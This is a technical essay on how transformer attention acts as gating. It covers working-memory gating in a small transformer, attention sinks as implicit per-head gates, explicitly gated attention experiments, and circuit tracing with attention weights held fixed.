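An LSTM's input and output gates have similar functions, but the gates in the brain model also select among addresses. Baldi and Vershynin use "output gating" differently, to mean multiplying one neuron's output by another's.

Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank tested the model on people, who saw letters and other symbols one at a time. For each item, people judged whether it matched the remembered item of the same category. A red frame meant they should then remember the new item instead, and a blue frame meant they should keep the old one. People responded more slowly when any of the three gates had to change setting from one trial to the next.

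### The task and the transformer

Traylor and colleagues turned this task into text. Each entry in a sequence consists of an instruction (store or ignore), one of two registers, a symbol, and the answer "same" or "different". The transformer has to predict the answer by comparing the new symbol with the one already in the named register. After the comparison, "store" puts the new symbol in the register, while "ignore" leaves the register unchanged.

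| Entry | Correct answer | Register 0 afterwards | Register 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| store, register 0, symbol 5 | different | 5 | 3 |
| store, register 1, symbol 3 | same | 5 | 3 |
| ignore, register 1, symbol 4 | different | 5 | 3 |
| ignore, register 0, symbol 5 | same | 5 | 3 |

Both registers use the same pool of symbols, so a symbol alone doesn't identify its register. Always answering "different" is about 66% accurate. The best shortcut that Traylor and colleagues tried, answering "same" whenever the sequence contains an instruction to store that symbol in that register, is 80% accurate.

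The transformer has two layers with two heads each and no feed-forward blocks, which makes its attention easier to study. Traylor and colleagues trained it for 60 passes through 100,000 sequences with ten answers each. They then analysed one model that answered every test question correctly.

The first of the transformer's two layers combines each entry's instruction, register and symbol into one vector at the symbol's position, and 85.8% of its attention stays within the entry. The second layer searches the earlier vectors for the answer, with 70.2% of its attention on the entry that last stored a symbol in the relevant register.

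### Editing the keys and the queries

Traylor and colleagues used *path patching* to find out what directs the second layer's attention. They ran the model on two sequences that differed in one token. Then they ran the first sequence again, but replaced selected keys or queries in the second layer with those computed from the other sequence. They left everything else the same, so any change in the prediction had to come from the replaced keys or queries.

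| Vector replaced in the second layer | Difference in the other sequence | Effect on attention |
|---|---|---|
| Key of the entry holding the current symbol | "store" becomes "ignore" | leaves that entry |
| Key of the entry holding the current symbol | the register changes | moves to an earlier entry for the register in question |
| Key of an older, superseded entry | the register changes | no shift |
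| Query of the entry being answered | the register changes | moves to the entry holding the other register's symbol |
| Query of the entry being answered | the instruction or symbol changes | no shift |

The first edit closes an input gate. It took attention away from the entry in every test case, although the entry's value hadn't changed. Across the test set, entries with "ignore" received 0.4% of the second layer's attention, and entries with "store" received 86.8%. The keys also encode the register, so they serve as addresses. Entries for the correct register received 92.5% of the attention, and entries for the wrong one received 3.3%.

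The queries work as output gates. Before the query was edited, 74.1% of the attention went to the entry holding the original register's symbol. After the edit, the attention moved to the matching entry for the other register, and the model's answer changed accordingly in every case. No edit to the query made the model attend to an entry marked "ignore".

Keys and queries can be described as two gates even though every attention score depends on both. Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026), in an expanded version of *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, argue that the brain's gates also depend on each other, since information must enter memory before it can leave. Changing a key makes one entry unavailable, while changing a query selects a different entry. These are the two ways a changed token can redistribute attention in Do and Thai's formula, and in this model each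 has a recognisable function.

The transformer resembles a gated memory less closely when a new symbol replaces an old one. A register in a gated memory loses its old symbol, but a transformer keeps every earlier entry, including those marked "ignore". Traylor and colleagues' edits to the keys suggest how the model avoids reading an outdated symbol. When they changed the register in the current entry's key, attention moved to an earlier entry. They hadn't altered the earlier entry's key or the query, so that entry's attention score stayed the same, and its weight rose only because a competing score had fallen.

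Suppose the current entry has a score of 6, an older entry for the same register has a score of 4, and an ignored entry has a score of 0. The softmax gives them weights of 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002. Lowering the first score to 0 raises the older entry's weight from 0.119 to 0.965. With a separate sigmoid for each score, the older entry's gate would have stayed the same. Competition between softmax weights is therefore part of how the model overwrites a register.

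### When training produces gates

These results come from one successful model. Traylor and colleagues trained 20 more from different random starting points. Five reached 100% accuracy and the rest scored between 94% and 99.99%. Three of those five soon passed both path-patching tests, one for input gating and one for output gating, on every example. Many of the other 15 failed the tests, with scores as low as 49%, so a transformer can do well on this task without learning the gates.

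Soni and colleagues investigated when the gates appear. They point out that attention multiplies vectors by design, but that this doesn't ensure a useful policy for storing and reading items. In their control tasks, each register had its own set of symbols, so the model no longer needed to track which register a symbol was in. When the ignored symbols came from these same sets, the model learned input gating but not output gating. When they came from a separate set, it learned neither.

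These controls complicate the comparison with people. Letters and other symbols also form separate sets in the human task, so that task is closer to the control task in which the transformer learned only input gating.

Soni and colleagues also tested models on sequences that mixed familiar pairings of register and symbol with pairings absent from training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training task | Gates learned | New pairings | Familiar pairings |
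|---|---|---|---|
| Shared symbols, 5% held out | input and output | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Shared symbols, 60% held out | input and output | 95.3 | 99.3 |
| Separate sets, ignored symbols from the same sets | input | 77.2 | 94.6 |
| Separate sets, ignored symbols from their own set | neither | 88.6 | 80.8 |

Models with both gates did much better on new pairings. But the model with only an input gate did worse on them than the model with neither gate, so adding a gate didn't always help. The training tasks also differed, so the gates may not account for the whole improvement.

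The task was harder to learn with more registers, even though a transformer can always look back at the whole sequence. With three registers, accuracy levelled off at 95.4%. Models that had first learned the two-register task passed 95% within a few rounds of training, while prior training on the control task helped much less. Sathe, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, likewise found that learning became harder for a transformer with full access to the past as the number of symbols to maintain increased.

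Traylor and colleagues didn't test whether the gates still work with unfamiliar symbols or more registers. They note that similar transformers learned a simpler storage task but performed poorly on sequences unlike their training data. Soni and colleagues tested new pairings and a third register, but not new symbols, and they describe their results as a proof of concept from a single kind of task. That task came from research on gating, and the controls show that the choice of task mattered.

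### Finding an item and using it

The path-patching results show how the model finds the right entry, but the model must also compare the stored symbol with the new one. Traylor and colleagues don't explain this step, and their finding that the new symbol in the query has no effect on attention makes it harder to explain. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, proves that in a simpler, one-layer transformer, a linear readout can't determine whether two letters are equal if the attention weights don't depend on the letters. The proof doesn't directly apply to Traylor and colleagues' model, because that model has a second layer and a direct path around attention. But their model also ends in a linear readout with no feed-forward block. The comparison may rest on small differences in attention that don't show in the reported averages.

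Larger models can attend to the right item and still answer incorrectly. Gong tested 15 pretrained language models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, on the N-back task, which requires judging whether each letter matches the one N places earlier. When the models missed a match, the attention heads most important for the task had usually attended to the right letter. They had attended elsewhere in only 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4.

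Sharpening these heads' attention raised d′, a measure of how well the models told matches from non-matches, by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information about the identity of the other letters raised it by 0.60. Attention had let the right letter through, but many heads in many layers had also passed on information about the others. By contrast, when a model wrongly accepted a repeated letter one place away from the correct position, a neighbouring letter had received more attention than the target in over 90% of cases.

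Larger models also depended less on a small number of heads. Disabling the ten most important heads lowered d′ by about 1.6 in the smallest models of one family, but by 0.21 in the largest model tested. Describing attention as a few gates may therefore fit the four-head transformer better than it fits a large language model. However, N-back has no instructions to store or ignore items, so Gong's results don't directly test whether large models learn such gates.

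### Does a gate need a separate control circuit?

Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues that ordinary attention has no real equivalent of the brain's gates. Circuits through the basal ganglia can permit or block access to a stored item, and reward signals adjust these circuits. Attention weights "rank relations inside the same operation that retrieves information". On this view, attention can retrieve items but has no independent circuit to control when retrieval happens.

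This is a fair description of a single head, but the model that Traylor and colleagues analysed has two layers. The first layer assembles the information that determines the second layer's keys and queries before the second layer retrieves anything. Path patching also changed the keys without changing the values, so control and content are separable. They have separate learned matrices, just as an LSTM has separate parameters for its gates and its content. An LSTM's gates would hardly qualify as gates if a gate had to belong to a separate module, because they are computed from the same two vectors as the content.

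Seol's objection is stronger for withholding every item at once, because a softmax head can reduce the weight on one item only by increasing the weight on others. The working-memory task doesn't test this case, since every question concerns a register that holds a symbol. Seol also distinguishes keeping every past token from actively protecting a few selected items. The return of attention to outdated entries showed that the transformer only keeps past tokens and doesn't protect selected ones.

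A second attention step can supply some of the missing control. Zheng, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Prefrontal Control over Hippocampal Episodic Memory for Goal-Directed Generalization*, built an agent that searches small mazes for a hidden target. One softmax retrieves a blend of its memories of earlier mazes. A second then divides attention between this blend and the agent's current state. With only two candidates, the weight on the retrieved memory is

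m = σ(s_memory − s_state)

where the two s terms are the attention scores. This is a sigmoid gate on the whole of what the first step retrieved, and it can close almost completely by shifting the weight to the current state. Reward shapes it as well, because Zheng and colleagues train the agent by reinforcement learning. Softmax attention can thus learn to withhold a memory, provided that it has something else to attend to.

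## The attention sink as a gate on each head, and gates added by design

In many language models, attention heads can shut out the other tokens by attending to the first token of the text. Later tokens give the first token a large attention weight whatever word it is, but its value vector is so small that it adds almost nothing to the output. Xiao and colleagues described this pattern in 2023 and called such a token an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a language model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average and 83% in one layer.

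Attention weights sum to 1, so any weight on the sink reduces the weight left for the other tokens. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the sink's weight act as a gate. This gate scales the whole output of a head, whereas each gate in the 2019 proof scales the content of one token.

### A gate inside the softmax

Let α₀, s₀ and v₀ be the sink's attention weight, score and value. We can split the head's output into the sink's part and the rest:

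out = α₀v₀ + (1 − α₀)r

Here r is the average of the other tokens' values, with their attention weights rescaled to sum to 1. If v₀ is zero, only (1 − α₀)r remains, and its first factor is a sigmoid:

1 − α₀ = σ(LSE − s₀)

LSE stands for log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other tokens' scores. It is the ln R of earlier sections, and this formula gives 1 − α₀, where α₀ = σ(s₀ − ln R) as before. LSE is at least as high as the highest of those scores, so a single token that matches the query well is enough to open the gate. When nothing matches, the sink's score exceeds LSE and the gate closes.

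The first token in the three-token head from the first section is a sink, because it has the highest score, 2, and a value of 0. The other scores are 1 and 0, so their LSE is ln(2.718 + 1) = 1.313 and the gate is σ(1.313 − 2) = 0.335. The other two values average 1.193 under the rescaled weights, and 0.335 × 1.193 gives the same output as before, 0.399. Raising the first score from 2 to 3 lowers the output to 0.186, because the gate falls to 0.156 while the average stays at 1.193.

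So a softmax head can reduce its total output even though its weights always sum to 1. Each head's gate comes from competition between tokens within that head, so closing one head does not change the weights in another.

GPT-OSS, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI, has a sink built into the softmax. Each head learns a number b, and the softmax adds exp(b) to the sum by which it divides. Nothing else in the head uses b. The output is then

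out = σ(LSE − b) × (the ordinary softmax average)

where LSE now covers all the tokens. This identity is exact, because the learned sink has no value vector and contributes exactly zero. In an ordinary model it is an approximation that depends on how small v₀ is.

A learned sink also changes how a head responds when all its scores fall together. Subtracting 5 from every score leaves the ordinary softmax result for the three-token head at 0.399. With a sink at b = 0, the same change lowers the result from 0.366 to 0.028, close to the 0.029 that separate sigmoid gates gave. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* traces the fixed setting b = 0 to a 2023 proposal by Evan Miller. It also reports that the smaller GPT-OSS model puts 34% to 48% of its attention on the learned sinks, and that the first token's value has an ordinary length in that model.

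The algebra alone doesn't show that a head has a gate, because we can split any weighted average this way around any token. If we treat the second token of the small head as the sink, the factor is 0.755 and the remaining average is −0.119. Their product is −0.090, and the token we left out adds the missing 0.489. The factor is a gate only if the token left out contributes nothing. Otherwise the head blends the two parts, much as the update gate of Bahdanau and colleagues blends old content with new.

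The further the gate closes, the smaller v₀ must be for the approximation to hold. Suppose the sink has a weight of 0.9 and its value is a tenth as long as r. The sink then contributes a vector 0.09 times as long as r, while all the other tokens together contribute one 0.10 times as long, so the approximation is poor when the gate is nearly shut. In the ordinary 124-million-parameter model that *Abstention and Noise Filtering* examines, the first token's value was 0.42 times as long as a typical value, and in a 350-million-parameter model the ratio was 0.36. Fu and colleagues found lengths much closer to zero in larger models.

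### Where the sink's score comes from

The gate's threshold, s₀, is the match between the current query and the sink's key. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain why that key hardly varies. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early layers transform it the same way in every text. It acquires enormous values in a few coordinates, and the normalization before each attention layer reduces it to almost the same vector, whichever token it is. In the seven models they tested, over 98% of the vocabulary behaved this way when placed first.

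In GPT-2, part of the sink's attention score doesn't depend on the query. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced this part to a constant vector b that the model adds to every query. The vector adds b·k₀ to the score, where k₀ is the sink's key. Setting these constants to zero cut the average weight on the first token from 56.3% to 25.1%. Giving the first token the position vector of the second cut that weight to 1.7%.

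Like the learned number in GPT-OSS, the constant part sets a default threshold. The gate still depends on the text because LSE does. Many models form sinks without such a query constant, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce the same pattern through different mechanisms.

### Whether the sink contributes nothing

Fu and colleagues tested the assumption about v₀ by setting the first token's value to zero in two language models. They did this first in every head, then only in heads where the first token received more than 75% of the attention. The table gives the average score on nine benchmarks and the score on one of them, MMLU, which tests general knowledge.

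| Heads with the value set to zero | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, MMLU | Qwen3-14B, average | Qwen3-14B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.36 | 75.42 | 66.91 | 79.05 |
| Every head | 64.10 | 50.27 | 65.90 | 74.67 |
| Heads with a strong sink | 70.38 | 75.46 | 67.09 | 79.05 |

Changing every head lowered the smaller model's MMLU score by 25 points, although the paper calls the loss negligible. The selective change did no harm. Heads with a strong sink therefore have a gate of the kind the identity describes. In at least some of the other heads, the first token supplies content that the model's performance depends on, and 1 − α₀ only sets the proportions in which that content is mixed with content from the other tokens.

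Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, separated these two cases in vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. A "do nothing" sink has a value near zero and lets the head leave a token's vector unchanged. A broadcast sink has a value of ordinary length and adds roughly the same vector to every token that attends to it. The two look identical in a plot of the attention weights. In DINOv2-G, a large model, sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had values less than a fifth of the usual length, while those in deeper layers were mostly broadcast sinks.

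They then intervened on each kind and measured how much the final patch vectors changed. For the "do nothing" sinks, setting the sink's value to zero or replacing it with the sink's value from another image had little effect. Substituting an ordinary token's value or removing the attention to the sink changed the vectors much more. The last result is what we would expect if the sink acts as a gate, presumably because the remaining weights then sum to 1 and the gate is fully open.

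A similar thing happens when language models read a long stream through a sliding window. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, recount that perplexity rises by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens leave the window, and that keeping four of them brings it back down. Those tokens carry little meaning, but they absorb attention that the heads would otherwise have to place elsewhere.

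Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero changed the final vectors substantially, so the simple gate reading fails for these sinks. But swapping in the value from another image changed them much less. If v₀ is nearly the same for every input, we can rewrite the output as

out = v₀ + (1 − α₀)(r − v₀)

The head then has a fixed default output, v₀, and the gate controls how far the current image can move the output from that default. This is still gating, though the head outputs v₀ instead of zero when the gate is closed. Fesser and colleagues ran these interventions only on vision models, so we don't know how often sinks work this way in language models.

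### Heads as routed experts

Fu and colleagues compare attention to a mixture-of-experts layer, in which a router sets how much each of several subnetworks, the experts, contributes for a given token. In their account, each attention head is an expert and its gate, 1 − α₀, does the routing. The comparison fits in that each head has its own gate, the gate varies from token to token, and the layer adds up the results. However, a typical router saves computation by running only a few experts, while an attention layer computes every head in full before multiplying some of them by nearly zero.

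In mixture-of-experts models, the router often keeps choosing the same few experts, a problem called collapse. To look for collapse in attention, Fu and colleagues averaged each head's gate over many tokens. In models from several families, some heads' gates were consistently open and many others were nearly always shut, and the imbalance was greater in larger models. Earlier studies had found that disabling over a quarter of a model's heads can leave its accuracy intact.

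Fu and colleagues then trained models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters with a penalty on unequal average gates within a layer, using ordinary attention, a learned sink or an explicit gate. The penalty raised the average score on ten benchmarks by between 0.15 and 1.40 points in all nine combinations of model size and attention type. Adding it to models that had already finished training was harder. The dominant heads changed little and the gates of the other heads rose to match, so they exempted the most active heads in each layer from the penalty.

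These gains suggest that the gates are worth controlling. They don't justify Fu and colleagues' use of a head's average gate as a measure of its importance, because later layers may not use the output of a head whose gate is wide open.

Looking only at the first token can also misjudge how open a head is. Punctuation marks sometimes attract large weights too, though they often carry information about the preceding words. In DeepSeek-V4, which has learned sinks, the first token still receives substantial attention. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest subtracting the weights of all tokens that have a large attention weight and a small value.

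### Gated attention

Qiu and colleagues gave attention layers an explicit gate of the form Y ⊙ σ(XW) from the first section, where X is now a token's vector as it enters the layer. They trained over 30 variants of models with 15 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. In the larger model, they tried the gate at five points in the layer, training each version on 400 billion tokens. The first six rows below compare those positions, with a separate gate value for each coordinate. The last two rows show a smaller gate with a single value per head and an ungated model with 50% more query heads.

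| Position of the gate | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| Queries | 201 | 5.981 | 58.74 |
| Keys | 25 | 6.016 | 59.18 |
| Values | 25 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Output of each head | 201 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| After the matrix that combines the heads | 100 | 6.017 | 59.41 |
| Output of each head, one number per head | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
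| No gate, more query heads | 201 | 5.953 | 58.45 |

Gates on queries and keys helped little. They change how well tokens match, whereas gates at the two successful positions control the content that passes through. A gate on each head's output worked best, and using a single number per head gave nearly nine-tenths of that gate's reduction in perplexity. That number multiplies the same quantity as Fu and colleagues' hidden gate. The extra parameters can't explain the gain, since the model with more heads added far more parameters and improved much less.

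Qiu and colleagues tested the gate in models with 1.7 billion parameters, narrowing other layers to keep the gated and ungated versions the same size. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate had lowered perplexity only from 6.180 to 6.130, but training was much steadier. In one deeper configuration, raising the peak learning rate from 0.0053 to 0.008 made the ungated model diverge. The gated model trained successfully at the higher rate, reaching a perplexity of 7.078, compared with 7.363 for the ungated model at the lower rate.

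The largest difference appeared in long texts. At 32,000 tokens, the longest texts the models were trained on, the gated model scored 79.8 on RULER, a long-context test, and the ungated one 79.5. Qiu and colleagues then stretched the position encoding to allow 128,000 tokens without further training. At that length the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. They suspect that sinks adapt badly to the change. This fits the identity, because a new position encoding alters the attention scores, and therefore both LSE and s₀, while an explicit gate doesn't use those scores.

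### Which gates replace the sink

Adding the gate also reduced attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. If sinks exist because heads need a way to shut off their output, a gate should remove them only if, like 1 − α₀, it is specific to one head, depends on the input and can fall close to zero. Qiu and colleagues tested gates that lack at least one of these properties.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
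|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One per coordinate of each head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| The same gates for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Learned, but the same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The sink largely remained in all four deficient versions. A gate that couldn't fall below 0.5 hardly reduced the sink, even though the gate depended on the input and was specific to one head. A gate on a token's value can't replace the sink either, because it has the same setting for every query, and a head needs to close for some queries and open for others.

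Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison in models with 7 billion parameters, measuring how widespread sinks are with a sink ratio. The ratio was 46.0% without a gate. It fell to 6.4% with one gate per head computed from the current token's vector, but only to 41.3% when the per-head gates were learned constants. A single input-dependent gate for the whole layer reduced it to 31.2%. Gates computed from a token's position alone reduced it to 41.1%, and gates computed from the word alone to 31.1%. Sun and colleagues conclude that a sink is an implicit gate that depends on the input, and that it becomes unnecessary once the model has an explicit one.

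The constant gates are also a useful control because multiplying a head's output by fixed numbers adds nothing to what the layer can compute, since the matrix that follows could absorb them. Yet in Qiu and colleagues' experiment, the fixed multipliers lowered perplexity by 0.109, about two-fifths of the full gate's benefit. A fixed multiplier is linear, so this improvement can't come from added non-linearity, as they suggest. It must come from easier training or from chance differences between runs, and the full gate's gain may include some of the same effect.

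Non-linearity is a better explanation for the gates that do vary. In ordinary attention, one matrix turns a token into a value and another transforms the head's output, with only a weighted sum in between, so the two matrices act as a single linear map with limited capacity. An input-dependent gate between them lifts this restriction, but a gate placed after both doesn't, which matches the poor result for that position. Normalizing each head's output, which also breaks the linearity, lowered perplexity to 5.847 without any gate. A fall in perplexity is therefore weak evidence that heads needed a way to close, and the disappearance of the sink is stronger evidence.

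### A replication in which the gates stayed open

Rizwan and colleagues added the gate to much smaller transformers, with about a million parameters, and got an inconclusive result. The share of attention on the first token was 31.6% without the gate and 26.1% with it. Three ungated runs that differed only in their random seeds gave 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%, so a drop of 5.5 points could easily be due to chance.

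So little may have changed because the gates stayed mostly open. Their average value was 0.686 after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.116 in the model of Qiu and colleagues. The gates could close, but training had not yet taught them to, so these heads were much like the ones whose gates couldn't fall below 0.5. Adding a gate to the architecture therefore doesn't guarantee gating, and this result is little evidence about gates that do close.

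In a second, more informative experiment, Rizwan and colleagues trained the same ungated transformer to answer a question at the end of each sequence, without also having to predict every token. Attention to the first token fell from 31.6% to 4.9%. Accuracy on the questions stayed about the same, at 32% to 33%, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among the answers in the text. Predicting every token creates many positions where a head has nothing useful to read but still affects the loss. Training only on the answer leaves fewer such positions, so closing a head is useful less often.

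Sun and colleagues also removed most sinks without a gate. When they counted only positions from 1,024 onwards in the training loss, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, and perplexity stayed at 10.1. They argue that sinks mainly let heads that specialise in nearby words ignore distant ones. Both experiments left the softmax unchanged, so its constraint on the weights makes sinks possible but doesn't force a model to form them.

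### Abstaining and filtering noise

A head may need to pass on nothing, which *Abstention and Noise Filtering* calls abstention, and may also need to keep out irrelevant content carried by the tokens it attends to. Ordinary attention makes both difficult. The sink provides only abstention, because the factor 1 − α₀ shrinks the relevant and irrelevant content in the average r by the same proportion.

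*Abstention and Noise Filtering* tested abstention and filtering separately in models with 10 to 350 million parameters. A learned sink, like the one in GPT-OSS, let heads abstain, and a sigmoid gate computed from each token's own value let them filter. The table shows how much each lowered the validation loss, averaged over three runs.

| Change | 10M | 50M | 124M | 350M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a learned sink to ordinary attention | 0.0185 | 0.0068 | 0.0052 | 0.0103 |
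| Adding the value gate as well | 0.0036 | 0.0065 | 0.0054 | 0.0089 |

The value gate's contribution grew from a fifth of the sink's to roughly the same size. If the two mechanisms did the same job, the second row would be close to zero. The comparison at 350 million parameters is uncertain, because the sink's benefit was 0.0271 in one run and under 0.003 in the other two. The effects are also small throughout.

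The value gate alone did not remove the attention sink. At 124 million parameters, the first token received 7.1% of the attention with the value gate, compared with 6.0% in the ordinary model and 0.5% with a learned sink. In the gated model, the first token's value had an ordinary length, but its gate was closed. The token therefore contributed little to the head's output, and attention to it acted as an implicit gate by reducing that output.

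A further test added unrelated content to the shortest quarter of the values. A moderate amount raised the ordinary model's loss by 0.110. The increase was 0.021 with a learned sink, which reduced attention to the corrupted tokens from 36% to 20%. A simpler gate based only on the length of each value limited the increase to 0.042. That model gave the corrupted tokens 44% of its attention, but the gate filtered their values. At twice the amount of noise, the simpler gate did worse than no gate because the noise had made the values long enough to pass through it.

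The gate of Qiu and colleagues falls between these mechanisms. Because it depends on the current token, it can close a head for one query and open it for another. With a separate setting for each coordinate, it can also remove part of the blended content. But it can't remove one token's contribution and keep another's, because the softmax has already mixed the tokens.

### Gates and gradients

So far the hidden gate and the explicit gate have looked interchangeable, but they behave differently during training. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, examined how a gate on a head's output affects the gradients, the signals that tell each part of a network how to change. Consider the first token's value, v₀. Every later token t that attends to it sends back a gradient, and the total is

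Σₜ αₜ₀ Γₜ dₜ

where αₜ₀ is the weight that t gives the first token, dₜ is the gradient at the head's gated output, and Γₜ holds the gate values, which lie between 0 and 1. In ordinary attention Γₜ is missing. Closing the hidden gate means raising αₜ₀, which directs more of the gradient towards the sink's value. Closing an explicit gate lowers Γₜ and reduces the gradient to every token the head reads.

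Kim and colleagues found this reduction in the gradients of the first token's value. In their training runs, ungated models developed both heavy attention to the first token and unusually large first-token vectors, and gating weakened both. This may help explain the steadier training that Qiu and colleagues observed. Adding the gate to their 15-billion-parameter model reduced the largest activations from about 1,053 to 94. However, the argument about gradients holds the incoming gradients dₜ fixed, and in a real training run the gate would change those too.

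The explicit gate can also scale each coordinate differently, whereas the hidden gate multiplies the whole head by one number. In a gated model with about a billion parameters, Kim and colleagues compared two kinds of patterns across tokens: those closely tied to the sink and those that were not. The gate removed over 95% of the raw strength of both. After they rescaled each coordinate to a common size, the sink-related patterns kept 74.0% of their strength and the others 94.5%. When they replaced the separate gate values with their average, the figures were 95.7% and 99.0%. Most of the gate's selectivity therefore came from treating coordinates differently.

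### What the gains imply about ordinary attention

The evidence on sinks suggests that ordinary attention already has gates, despite the success of adding explicit ones. Heads with a strong sink and an empty value already multiply their output by a sigmoid gate, and the sink largely disappears when an explicit gate can serve the same function. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun and colleagues, perplexity was 10.1 both without an explicit gate and with one per head, so the implicit gate was apparently good enough.

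The hidden gate does have costs. A model has to keep a real token's value close to zero and reserve part of its matching system for it. Fu and colleagues found that queries in ordinary models cluster around the sink's key while other keys keep away from it, which leaves less room to distinguish the remaining tokens. A learned sink removes this burden without adding a separate gating network. In their comparison without the balancing penalty, it did about as well as an explicit gate:

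| Attention | 0.6B | 1B | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.54 | 42.59 | 45.46 |
| Learned sink | 40.31 | 43.27 | 46.35 |
| Explicit gate per head | 40.43 | 42.69 | 46.30 |

These are average scores on the ten benchmarks. At this scale, much of the advantage of gated attention may therefore come from freeing the first token from its role as a sink, rather than from giving heads a new ability. Qiu and colleagues also saw gains from finer gates in their larger models, and they did not test a learned sink alongside those gates.

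An explicit gate also doesn't replace every function of sinks. Fesser and colleagues trained vision transformers with and without the gate of Qiu and colleagues. The gate reduced "do nothing" sinks from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a separate channel for information shared by the whole image, with a penalty on sending that information through attention, reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, was 60.2% for the ordinary model, 61.0% with the gate and 60.6% with both additions. The models thus had similar accuracy despite very different numbers of sinks.

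## Circuit analysis with attention weights held fixed

Attention weights work as gates because they change with the input. But researchers who trace computations through transformers often record the weights during one run and then treat them as constants, so that each head multiplies its content by fixed numbers. This makes it easy to calculate how much each token contributed, but it doesn't show why the head attended where it did.

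### Where a head reads and what it moves

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the split behind this practice. They studied small transformers with no feed-forward layers and described attention heads as moving information from one token's vector to another's. A head's four learned matrices work in pairs. The query and key matrices matter only through their product, W_QK = W_QᵀW_K, which sets the attention scores. The value and output matrices matter only through W_OV = W_O W_V, which determines what the head reads from one token and adds to another. These pairs are the query-key circuit and the output-value circuit. Leaving out the scaling of the scores, the earlier formula for a head's output becomes

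outᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

where the weights aᵢⱼ are the softmax of the scores xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ.

An attention head isn't linear in its input, because the token vectors determine both the attention weights and the content they multiply. If the weights are held fixed, the output is a linear function of the tokens. In the gate formula from the 2019 proof, f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X)), this means replacing σ(g(X)) with constants.

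In the three-token head from the first section, the first token gets no credit when the attention weights are held fixed, because its value is 0. But its score still affects the output by changing the weights on the other two tokens. Holding the weights constant removes both kinds of gating from Do and Thai's formula and leaves only value transport.

The two circuits are algebraically separate, but training may still coordinate them. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found preliminary evidence that where a model moves information is linked to what it moves. They trained some features jointly with a way of moving them between tokens, and others without regard to movement. The jointly trained features were somewhat easier to interpret and usually reconstructed the layer better for the same number of active features.

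### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, held attention weights fixed to map how a language model arrives at a particular word. Their method first breaks the model's internal vectors into features, which are directions that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as "Sally" or "correct answer". It then builds an attribution graph, with a node for each active feature and an edge for each contribution one feature makes to another.

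The contributions add up only if the interactions between features are linear. Ameisen and colleagues therefore fix the attention weights and normalization factors at the values they take on a given prompt. They also replace the feed-forward layers with trained substitutes built from features, and add error terms for whatever the substitutes miss. This model reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate at one point and may be inaccurate further away.

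Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write out the part of an edge that passes through attention. For a source feature s at position pₛ and a target feature t at position pₜ in the next layer, it is

Σₕ aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ Oₕ Vₕ vₛ) × attentionₕ(pₛ, pₜ)

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the two features, and vₛ and vₜ are their directions. Vₕ and Oₕ are the value and output matrices of head h. The bracketed term measures how strongly the head maps the source feature to the target feature, and the attention weight scales the result, as a gate would.

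Each head's term in the sum is its *head loading*. The original graphs didn't separate the heads, because a great many chains of heads can link features several layers apart. Kamath and colleagues describe the model's vectors with features at every layer, so each edge crosses only one attention layer, but the contributions that pass through the feed-forward layers are no longer linear.

Holding attention weights fixed does little harm when the part of the computation that matters lies outside them. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied the method to FLUX.1, an image-generating transformer. When prompted for a white stop sign, the model tended to draw a red one. Using the graph, the researchers traced a feature for redness partly to features on the words "stop sign". On three prompts of this kind, suppressing the redness feature alone corrected only a minority of images.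 Also suppressing three of its sources in the graph gave the requested colour in 26 to 30 of every 30 images. The graph was therefore useful for finding where to intervene, although Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that it can't explain why the model attends where it does.

### What the graphs leave out

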